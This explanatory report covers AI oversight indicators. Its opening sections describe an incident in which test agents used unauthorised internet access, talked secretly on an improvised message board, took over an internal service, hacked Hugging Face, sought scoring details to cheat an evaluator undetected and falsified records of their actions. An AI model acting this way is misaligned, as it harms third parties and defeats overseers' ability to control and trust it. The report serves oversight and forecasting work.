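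### Who noticed the Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for cybersecurity skills broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other people. Developers have an advantage over outside forecasters, because they can watch their own systems every day. A technical report by OpenAI gives the dates on which its staff noticed something wrong, and Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) tells the victim's side:

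| Date | What people noticed | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and agents using the internet without permission | The security leaders did not grasp the importance of this until later |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raised an alert, which staff traced to agents in a cybersecurity test | On-call staff decided the test need not stop |
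| 5 July | After an outage, staff found that agents had taken control of an internal service | OpenAI shut the service down, made repairs and resumed cyber tests on 7 July |
| 11–16 July | Hugging Face detected the intrusion with the help of AI | It announced the attack on 16 July without knowing whose model was responsible |
| 17 July | OpenAI read about the attack | It asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether its own data was safe |
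| 19–20 July | A new alert led OpenAI to evidence linking its agents to the attack | It told Hugging Face and stopped the tests |

OpenAI took about eight weeks after the first observation to find the right explanation. On 17 July it still thought it might be a victim. It publicly took responsibility on 21 July and called the attack "an unprecedented cyber incident", according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026).

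The alert of 27 June looks more obvious now than it would have at the time. A test that asks agents to hack will produce suspicious activity even when it goes as planned, so the staff on call had a ready explanation for the alert. OpenAI's response to the discovery on 5 July is harder to excuse. Agents had taken over a real service inside the company, and OpenAI restarted cyber tests two days later. It had repaired the weakness it knew about, but the agents found another the next day.

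Information also failed to reach the people who needed it. One team had seen the agents' messages in May, as had the 27 June responders. But in early July, the leaders in charge of detecting and handling incidents did not know that the message board existed or why it mattered. OpenAI concedes in its report that, with hindsight, some of the early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

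OpenAI also had an automatic system that might have caught the agents. The system reviews what agents do in OpenAI's public products, but OpenAI did not use it in the research environment. When staff later ran it on a set of records from the incident, it flagged many dangerous actions. This does not show how many harmless actions it would have flagged during months of ordinary testing.

Anthropic and Meta said in the following weeks that their models had also hacked real systems during tests, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

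### A foreseeable skill and an unexpected group

On 22 July, the day after OpenAI's announcement, Epoch AI's *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* (2026) argued that nobody should have been surprised by the models' ability to do this. Several independent tests had shown that leading models could find unknown weaknesses in real software and use them to attack realistic systems. In trials by the UK's AI Security Institute, GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved, consistently took over a simulated company network, an attack the institute estimated would take human experts several working days.

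The argument depends on how recent the observer's evidence was. Epoch AI's own index of cyber ability shows GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Mythos far above the earlier trend. Observers who extended that trend instead of reading the latest test results would have underestimated both models. Epoch AI made its case after the attack, and it accepts that the exact details would have been hard to predict.

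Cotra helped investigate the incident for METR, where she now works, and Redwood Research, another AI safety group. She knew from OpenAI's first announcement that several models were involved, but she assumed that a few agents had escaped separately. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, she lists what she got wrong. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart were communicating, and 700 of them worked together on the attack. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week.

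She had also wrongly assumed that the agents wanted to steal the answers to their test. Most of those that attacked Hugging Face were looking for information about how the test was scored, so that they could cheat without the automatic scorer detecting it. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to help the others, and some tried to falsify the records of what they had done.

Epoch AI and Cotra can both be right, because they are discussing different things. The earlier tests gave a model a target and measured whether it could break in. Even a perfect score would not have shown what hundreds of agents would do if they found a way to talk to one another. There had been some warning that models would break rules. Epoch AI mentions that in an earlier trial by the AI Security Institute, a model accidentally given an impossible task tried to get into the testing system itself. OpenAI's staff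 had a closer warning, since they had seen agents using a message board in May.

Cotra considers the incident "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover", though nobody knows how to measure that distance. At the end of August 2026, she also forecast more specifically that within six months the most advanced agents would probably be able to keep a hidden operation running inside an AI company. Her last upward revision after a surprise looks too high so far, which is a reason for caution about this one. This forecast will also be harder to score, because investigators would find little evidence of a well-hidden operation.

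## Which measurable signs could warn AI overseers

OpenAI's staff saw an agent using an improvised message board in May 2026, but they had not decided beforehand what seeing this would mean or who should act on it. Military intelligence has a method for avoiding this problem. Cynthia Grabo, an American analyst who spent much of the Cold War watching for signs of a Soviet attack, described it in a classified handbook in the early 1970s. A shortened version was later published as *Anticipating Surprise*.

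Analysts begin with a hypothesis, such as that a neighbour is preparing to attack, and list the steps the neighbour would probably take first. Each step is an indicator, and a good indicator is likely if the hypothesis is true and unlikely otherwise. In October 1973, Egyptian troop movements towards the Suez Canal were as likely in an exercise as in an attack, but the sudden departure of Soviet advisers' families was much more likely before an attack. Analysts who have written down in advance that such a departure would be alarming will find it harder to explain away.

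AI overseers can use the same method even if no enemy is preparing anything. Their hypotheses might be that a system can do more than its tests show, or that AI is speeding up its own development. For each hypothesis, they need a quantity to watch, a level that counts as a warning, and an agreed response. Without an agreed response, a warning may lead only to discussion of whether it matters.

### Tests that have stopped measuring

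As models near a test's ceiling, estimates of their ability become less certain. Evaluators can track this by dividing the upper end of the 95% interval by the lower end. When METR enlarged its task collection in January 2026, this ratio fell from about 12 to about 4 for Claude Opus 4.5. But it was back to about 12 for Claude Opus 4.6, which came out a few weeks later.

Evaluators could agree that once the upper end of an estimate's interval is more than ten times the lower end, they will stop quoting a single figure, treat the model's ability as unknown above the lower end, and switch to harder tasks they have already built. That would prevent some confident mistakes. Understanding AI pointed out that the 12-hour estimate for Opus 4.6 was twice the figure for GPT-5.2, the leader two months earlier. But the interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, so it included the older model's estimate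 of about six hours.

A wide interval can also mean that a test has too few tasks. *How to game the METR plot*, a critical blog post, counts only 14 tasks in the range that mattered most for the leading models of 2025. Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded on about 60% of tasks that take people one to two hours, but its estimated horizon was only 59 minutes because it failed every task that takes two to four hours. A shortage of tasks tends to widen the interval in both directions, while a ceiling mostly raises the upper end.

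This warning sign has already appeared. By May, METR considered its older tasks unreliable above 16 hours, and in the title of their November results, Kinniment and colleagues described AI capabilities as "getting harder to measure". The developers' own tests have the same problem. A post quoted in *wunan's shortform* reported that all the tests of AI research ability in one Anthropic system card, the document a company publishes with a new model, were close to saturation.

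Another warning sign is a score that keeps rising as evaluators put more effort into elicitation. They can check by running the same test with one, ten and a hundred times the standard computing budget. If the score levels off, more computing probably won't reveal much more ability. If it is still rising at the largest budget, evaluators should report the score as a lower limit and find out how much computing a determined user could obtain.

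Models were still getting further through AISI's cyber ranges at the largest budget tested in the institute's March paper. Developers may be able to use much larger budgets. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the forecaster Peter Wildeford guesses that AI companies use their models with about 10,000 times as much computing power as outsiders do. If he is right, that is four tenfold increases, and AISI's paper measured the effect of only one.

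A score can rise for the less worrying reason that the model made more attempts, if it can see when it has succeeded. A model with a 5% chance per attempt has a 92% chance of at least one success in fifty independent attempts, even though its ability hasn't changed. Repeated attempts are still dangerous in a cyberattack, where one success may be enough, but they matter less in research, where nobody may recognize the good attempt. Evaluators should therefore record whether the extra budget was used for longer work on one attempt or for more attempts.

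### Forecasts that keep missing on the same side

People can be wrong about AI's abilities even when their tests work well. A team can check for this by writing down, before each new model, a score it gives the model only a 20% chance of beating (the team's 80th percentile). If the team is well calibrated and the results are independent, three models in a row will beat their scores only 0.8% of the time (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008).

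Suppose the team is too cautious, and new models beat its 80th-percentile forecast 60% of the time. Three in a row would beat it 21.6% of the time, 27 times as often as if the forecasts were well calibrated. After seeing that happen, a manager who had put the chance that the team was too cautious at 10% should raise it to 75%. The agreed response could be to raise the team's forecasts, bring forward any safeguards that depend on them, and ask someone else to make the next set.

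The 0.8% is too low if the results share a cause. One new training method might improve coding, mathematics and hacking together, and three results that always moved together would all beat their forecasts 20% of the time. The 0.8% is also too low if someone picks the three results after seeing the outcomes. In a series of twenty independent forecasts, a well-calibrated team has about an 11% chance of seeing at least three results in a row beat their forecasts. The team should therefore say in advance which results it will count.

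Recent evidence on whether forecasters underestimate AI progress is mixed. Forecasts made in 2022 were far too low for all four of the AI results that the organizers could score by 2025, but one-year forecasts for 2025 missed in both directions, and Ajeya Cotra's upward revision in early 2026 looks too high so far. Forecasts of how much AI speeds up AI research have leaned more toward underestimation. According to Mowshowitz, the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Anthropic's system cards gave at least 1.5 times and about 1.7 times, and METR's November estimate was about 1.9 times. These three figures count as one surprise because they measure the same quantity and use overlapping data.

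### Answers that people cannot check or follow

When a model's answer differs from a test's answer key, an expert can rework the problem and decide which is right. The indicator is the share of these cases in which the model is right, which rises as models become more accurate than the key. Once that share passes half, evaluators should no longer count a differing answer as the model's mistake without checking it.

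A model may also win many disputes because the answer key is careless. Evaluators can test for this by rechecking a weaker model's disputes on the same questions, since a very bad key will be wrong in many of those too. The experts should also work without seeing the model's argument, because a strong model may persuade them of something false. In *TheoPhysEval*, the test of theoretical physics, GPT-6 Astra had won all but one of its disputes by the end. This is a strong signal, though it comes from only 50 problems in one science.

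People may also be able to confirm that a result is right without understanding how the model reached it or why it holds. Each quarter, evaluators could ask qualified people to explain a sample of a model's successful results, with a fixed time for each. A fall in the share they can explain would be the warning sign. A developer might then slow its use of such results in important systems until reviewers caught up, or build better tools for explaining them.

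*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) treats this as part of the oversight gap, the difference between how much oversight AI research needs and how much it gets. The gap can grow because models produce more work than people can review, because the work uses unfamiliar mathematics, or because researchers who no longer write code lose the detailed knowledge they need to find errors. It can also shrink, because AI systems leave more complete records than human researchers do and people who spend less time on routine coding can spend more on review.

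Reviewers may fail to explain a result because they are tired, short of time or trained in the wrong field, or because the result is long and untidy rather than deep, so a failure doesn't necessarily mean that the model has surpassed its reviewers. A person reading one line per second for eight hours a day would need about 590 days to read the 17 million lines of the Riemann hypothesis proof, which proof checkers could confirm without anyone understanding it. Reviewers can control for some of these problems by including human results of similar length in the sample. Without a regular series of such exercises, the current evidence consists of striking cases and doesn't show a trend.

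Some of the measures proposed by Chan and colleagues would provide a warning sign. They suggest that companies recheck work their staff had approved, count the errors reviewers missed, and track how researchers divide their time. They rate the rechecks as the most demanding of the oversight measures, but rechecking would show whether reviewers were catching errors, not only whether they felt they understood the work.

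### Is AI research speeding up?

If AI makes AI research faster, the other indicators give less warning because models improve more between readings. Overseers should therefore track how fast a developer's models improve compared with an earlier period. METR made the most detailed outside attempt to measure this at Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes the work, which took the equivalent of two and a half full-time people from 12 August to 29 October. METR held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on test results, computing power, staff numbers and AI use.

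Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The public part of the evidence uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score:

| Basis of the estimate | Recent rate of progress ÷ earlier rate |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | About 2, though 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised the team |
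| Anthropic's index, main analysis | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same index with other reasonable assumptions | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 |

*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that the interval of 1.5 to 2.8 covers uncertainty in each model's score but not the choice of models or the assumed spread of task difficulty. Changing the assumption about difficulty can lower the estimate to as little as 1.1, which would mean almost no acceleration, and METR found that most of the alternative assumptions fitted the data about equally well. The public figures are therefore suggestive but would not be enough on their own.

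METR offers two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4 when it includes every developer. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later progress, or its models may be less specialized for benchmarks than other companies' models. Unreleased models also affect the result. When Anthropic's internal models are included, the argument that there was a single jump with Claude Mythos and no change in the rate of progress does not hold. Mowshowitz says someone who looked only at the public models could make that argument.

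Even a real acceleration might have causes other than AI doing research. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) found that progress had sped up on three of four measures. The exception was a machine-learning test that allows only five attempts and no outside tools. The best explanation for the acceleration was the arrival in 2024 of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Their scores rose two to three times as fast as those of other models. Developers had found a better way to train models for tasks whose answers a computer can check.

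METR was confident that faster growth in the computing power used to train models did not cause the acceleration at Anthropic. It thought that factors other than AI probably mattered a good deal in late 2025, but that by October 2026 AI accounted for most of the increase, perhaps 80%. This was a subjective estimate, and Anthropic's staff did not agree on the share.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, thinks 80% is too high. Researchers also need computing power for experiments, and a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong reason to buy more of it. Tadepalli uses a model in which:

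software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

If labour and research compute grow by the same factor, labour accounts for 55% of the proportional gain. Applying that share to METR's 80% attributes about 44% to AI. But this argument depends on how much research compute Anthropic added, and a company that buys more compute because AI has made its researchers faster is still speeding up because of AI. An overseer who needs to know how soon the next model will arrive should care less about this dispute than about the total, though the dispute matters more to someone deciding whether limits on computing power would slow development.

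### Twelve times faster at a desk

Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that doubling the pace of AI progress implies a much larger speed-up in researchers' work. She treats a model's capability as the product of its training compute and the efficiency of its algorithms. If the two contributed equally to past progress and compute keeps growing at its old rate, efficiency must improve three times as fast for the overall pace to double. If efficiency supplied two-thirds of past progress, it must improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra uses a range of two to three to allow for uncertainty.

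Researchers improve efficiency by running experiments, so they need computing power as well as labour. If the two matter equally, doubling the rate of improvement through labour alone takes four times as much labour, and tripling it takes nine times as much. The easiest ideas also run out sooner when research goes faster. Cotra roughly estimates that Anthropic's researchers now work as though they had ten times as many hours.

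In informal polls on Anthropic's internal chat in October, staff reported an average speed-up of about twelve times with the company's best internal model. Cotra finds the agreement striking, but METR treated the polls as very loose evidence. People are poor judges of how much AI helps them. In May, METR (2026) had already criticized Anthropic for relying on a small staff survey in its February risk report. The company had also counted a missing answer as a "no". METR agreed that the risk was very low but thought the survey did little to establish it. It asked for leading indicators, which change before the danger arrives, and faulted the report for overlooking a large acceleration that stopped short of full automation.

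Code output is also easy to misread. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025, but an engineer can write eight times as much code and still wait a week for an experiment to finish. Code output and self-reported speed can show that people work differently, but overseers need to compare them with a measure of what the work achieves.

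Cotra writes that if the acceleration feeds on itself, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, accepts that full automation of AI research now looks closer, but draws a weaker conclusion about what would follow. The doubling is evidence against the view that a shortage of computing power would stop faster labour from helping at all, but shortages could still slow progress later, when labour has grown much further. METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without people, although researchers saw "signs of life". The indicator is therefore good evidence that overseers have less time than they expected, and weaker evidence about how far the acceleration will go.

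### What Anthropic removed from the assessment

Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information before METR published. It removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks, to protect "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could tell readers where a redaction mattered but not what it concealed, and it conceded that readers had to rely on its judgement more than would be ideal.

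Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder responsible for its safety policy, agreed with many of the conclusions and accepted that the redactions made them harder to check. The reason for the redactions is plausible, because a detailed account of how one company sped up its research could help others do the same. But the company also had a commercial interest in secrecy, and outsiders cannot tell how much each reason contributed.

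METR considered the redacted evidence more informative than the public evidence, but wrote that much of it had several plausible interpretations and that both its own staff and Anthropic's were significantly uncertain. This only partly supports Mowshowitz's view that the redactions mean METR has a stronger case than it could publish. Readers can reasonably give METR's overall judgement more weight than the public index, but can't treat the redacted evidence as proof.

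METR also compared its findings with what Anthropic had published in August. The public version of the company's risk report said that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, the private version gave a central estimate just below two, which Anthropic thought was more likely to be too high than too low. It added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR estimated from the private figures that one of the company's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97 times.

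The public statement was arithmetically defensible, since the estimate of 1.97 is less than two. But it was misleading about the evidence because, like the CIA's most probable date for the Soviet bomb, it sounded firm and hid how close the estimate was to two. If the standard error were 0.3, for example, there would be a 46% chance that the true figure was above two. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the models of mid-July posed little catastrophic risk, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

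### A steady reading at Google DeepMind

According to Decrypt, Google DeepMind concluded in October that its own AI progress, by contrast, had shown no significant speed-up, even though AI wrote most of its production code. Its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, had scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and organizational investment.

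According to The News International, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of Google DeepMind's leaders, said in an interview published on 29 November that recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors, was a major factor in the company's recent gains. AI's contribution may have grown quickly after the October report, or Kavukcuoglu may have been speaking loosely about ordinary coding help. His statement and the report's could also both be true of the same period. If new ideas become harder to find, a company may need increasing help from AI just to keep progress steady. Its index would then show no acceleration, even though progress would slow without AI.

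METR examined Anthropic's data, while Google DeepMind reached its October conclusion itself. The companies also use different indexes and baseline periods, so their figures are not directly comparable. Even so, the disagreement is a reason not to assume that METR's finding at Anthropic applies to every developer. It also shows why one above-trend result is hard to interpret. Google DeepMind's ordinary explanation for Argon's score may well be right, but the company should say in advance how many more such results would change its mind.

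### Why training compute is a weak indicator

Governments have often used training compute to decide which models deserve attention. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Compute is an attractive indicator because companies know roughly how much they will use before training starts, and large computing centres are hard to hide.

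Training compute works as a measure of capability only if the same number of operations produces about the same ability over time. Suppose better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given ability by two-thirds every year. A 2028 model could then match a 2026 model trained with 10^26 operations while using only about 1.1 × 10^25. An overseer who watched only for models above 10^26 operations would miss the later one.

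*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) disclosed on 4 December that most of the Claude models Anthropic released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, were trained with fewer than 10^26 operations. Public estimates had usually been too high, and better algorithms had contributed more than compute to the recent growth in capability. McCandlish confirmed that the figures included the later stages of training.

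The forum post *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) describes this as very bad news for international agreements that would depend on monitoring large computing clusters, since smaller clusters might soon be enough to train dangerous models. A reply points out that the statement covers only most of the models, so the strongest ones may have used more. Compute also remains useful for tracking research itself. Kaplan still calls it "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, and a record of how a company divided its compute would help test Tadepalli's explanation of the acceleration. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes that companies regularly disclose this division and that an independent auditor check it.

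In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a more direct measure, based on how well a language model predicts the next piece of text during pretraining, the first stage of training. The model's average error is called the loss, and a related measure, perplexity, is e^loss. A perplexity of eight means that the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing between eight equally likely options. Both figures fall as the model's predictions improve. Pachocki suggested that developers agree on limits and cross each one only after reaching a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. This would give the measure an agreed response, which many indicators lack.

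Perplexity would reflect improvements in algorithms that compute, a count of operations, misses. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a METR staff member who considers it much better than compute for that reason. But perplexity does not capture the later stage of reinforcement learning, in which models learn to solve scientific problems and write software. Pachocki himself lists this weakness, along with the difficulty of comparing companies and the lack of a known minimum value.

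A company could also cheat a perplexity limit by making its model worse at predicting text in a way that barely affects its usefulness. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) point out in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* that a model could be extremely capable without ever using the letter Z. If one piece of text in a hundred contained a Z and the model made each of those a million times less likely than it should, its loss would rise by about 0.14 and its perplexity by about 15%. Larsen and colleagues still support perplexity limits as one measure among several. They also see a remarkable acceleration over the past year in the figures OpenAI published, which is some evidence from a second developer for the pattern METR found at Anthropic.

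### Acting on what is observed or expected

Anthropic's safety policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy, includes a threshold for accelerated research. According to Cotra's summary of the version in force since July 2026, the company meets the threshold when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research. AI must also be a plausible cause of the increase.

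A doubling in the rate of progress takes time to appear in measurements. Suppose the rate doubles overnight and the company measures its average over the previous twelve months. After six months the measured rate will be 1.5 times the old one, and it will take a full year to reach twice the old one. A shorter window reacts faster but gives noisier readings because it contains fewer new models. A threshold that triggers when the company expects a doubling avoids this delay and can allow time to prepare.

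Outsiders can't easily check what a company expects, so a company can lower its forecast slightly to stay below a threshold or raise it slightly to impress investors. Forecasts of AI progress have also been wrong in both directions. A company can reduce these problems by recording a probability and a date for each forecast, letting an outsider see them, and publishing how accurate they were.

In early November Anthropic told investors in the filing for its share sale that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. METR published its assessment on 5 November, and Cotra concluded from it that Anthropic had already met the threshold. In an amended filing on 10 November, Anthropic said it had met the threshold "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress". It added that it was not relying on observations of current models.

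Anthropic and Cotra may disagree partly because METR and the policy use different baselines. METR compared recent progress with the period from March 2024 to October 2025, part of which was relatively slow for Anthropic. The policy uses the fastest sustained rate before AI made much difference. Twice METR's baseline rate could therefore be less than twice the policy's. METR's result makes it likely that Anthropic was near the threshold, but does not by itself show when the company crossed it.

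The expectation clause did let Anthropic declare the threshold met while people were still arguing about the measurement. That is an advantage, but the declaration came months after the private risk report had called a doubling plausible. A better rule would set different actions for expected and observed crossings. An expected crossing could start preparations that are easy to reverse, such as more monitoring of internal agents and an outside review. An observed crossing could require the company to delay the next model until it had met specific safety conditions.

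Without such conditions, leaders can be alarmed and still carry on. On 12 September, while METR was examining the company's data, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to "slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models". *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that appeal alongside METR's finding. A single company may have good reason not to slow down alone, but a condition agreed in advance would show whether and when it intended to slow down.

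### Who should read the indicators

Developers get the evidence first. Most of their employees may be able to use a new model long before its release, and some models never reach the public, so outsiders who watch only public releases will measure acceleration late. But the developers' staff have careers and shares that depend on what they find, and they work for the people who would have to stop a profitable project.

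An outside evaluator with access like an employee's can overcome some of this. METR came close to having that access at Anthropic. Its staff could question researchers about what the numbers meant, and they found that the private risk report was less certain than the public one. By contrast, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on the company's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed that review or removed any part of it, though it did neither. An evaluator who sees only a report can criticize its reasoning but will seldom discover what the company left out.

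METR's access still had limits. Anthropic could refuse individual requests, and partway through the review it dropped a planned check of how it divided computing power between safety and capability research. METR did not ask to try the unreleased models itself. It takes no payment from developers but depends on their invitations, and it acknowledged that criticizing redactions could affect future access. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed their work. METR disclosed all of this, which helps readers judge its independence, but a right of access that did not depend on Anthropic's goodwill would help more.

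Chan and colleagues recommend that governments set up confidential reporting for the sensitive measures, possibly publishing only totals for the whole industry. Officials could then see data that a company has good reason to keep from its rivals, but they would need enough technical staff to interpret it and the authority to act. Inside the company, the indicators should go to at least one person who can stop a test or delay a model.

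More indicators also bring more false alarms. Suppose overseers check six indicators every quarter and each has a 5% chance of a false warning. If the errors are independent, there is a 26% chance of at least one false warning in a quarter and a 71% chance in a year. Waiting for two warnings in the same quarter cuts the quarterly chance of a false alarm to about 3%, but overseers would then miss a danger that first appeared in only one indicator. The errors may also not be independent, since one change in training or testing could affect several indicators.

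A false alarm might waste a few weeks of work if it leads only to repeating a test with ten times the budget. If it stops a company's main project, it could drive away customers, let a less careful rival take the lead, delay safety research that needs the new model, and make managers less willing to heed the next warning. A single indicator should therefore be enough to start an independent check, but a long pause should require either the result of that check or a danger so severe that waiting for the result would be worse than pausing without it.
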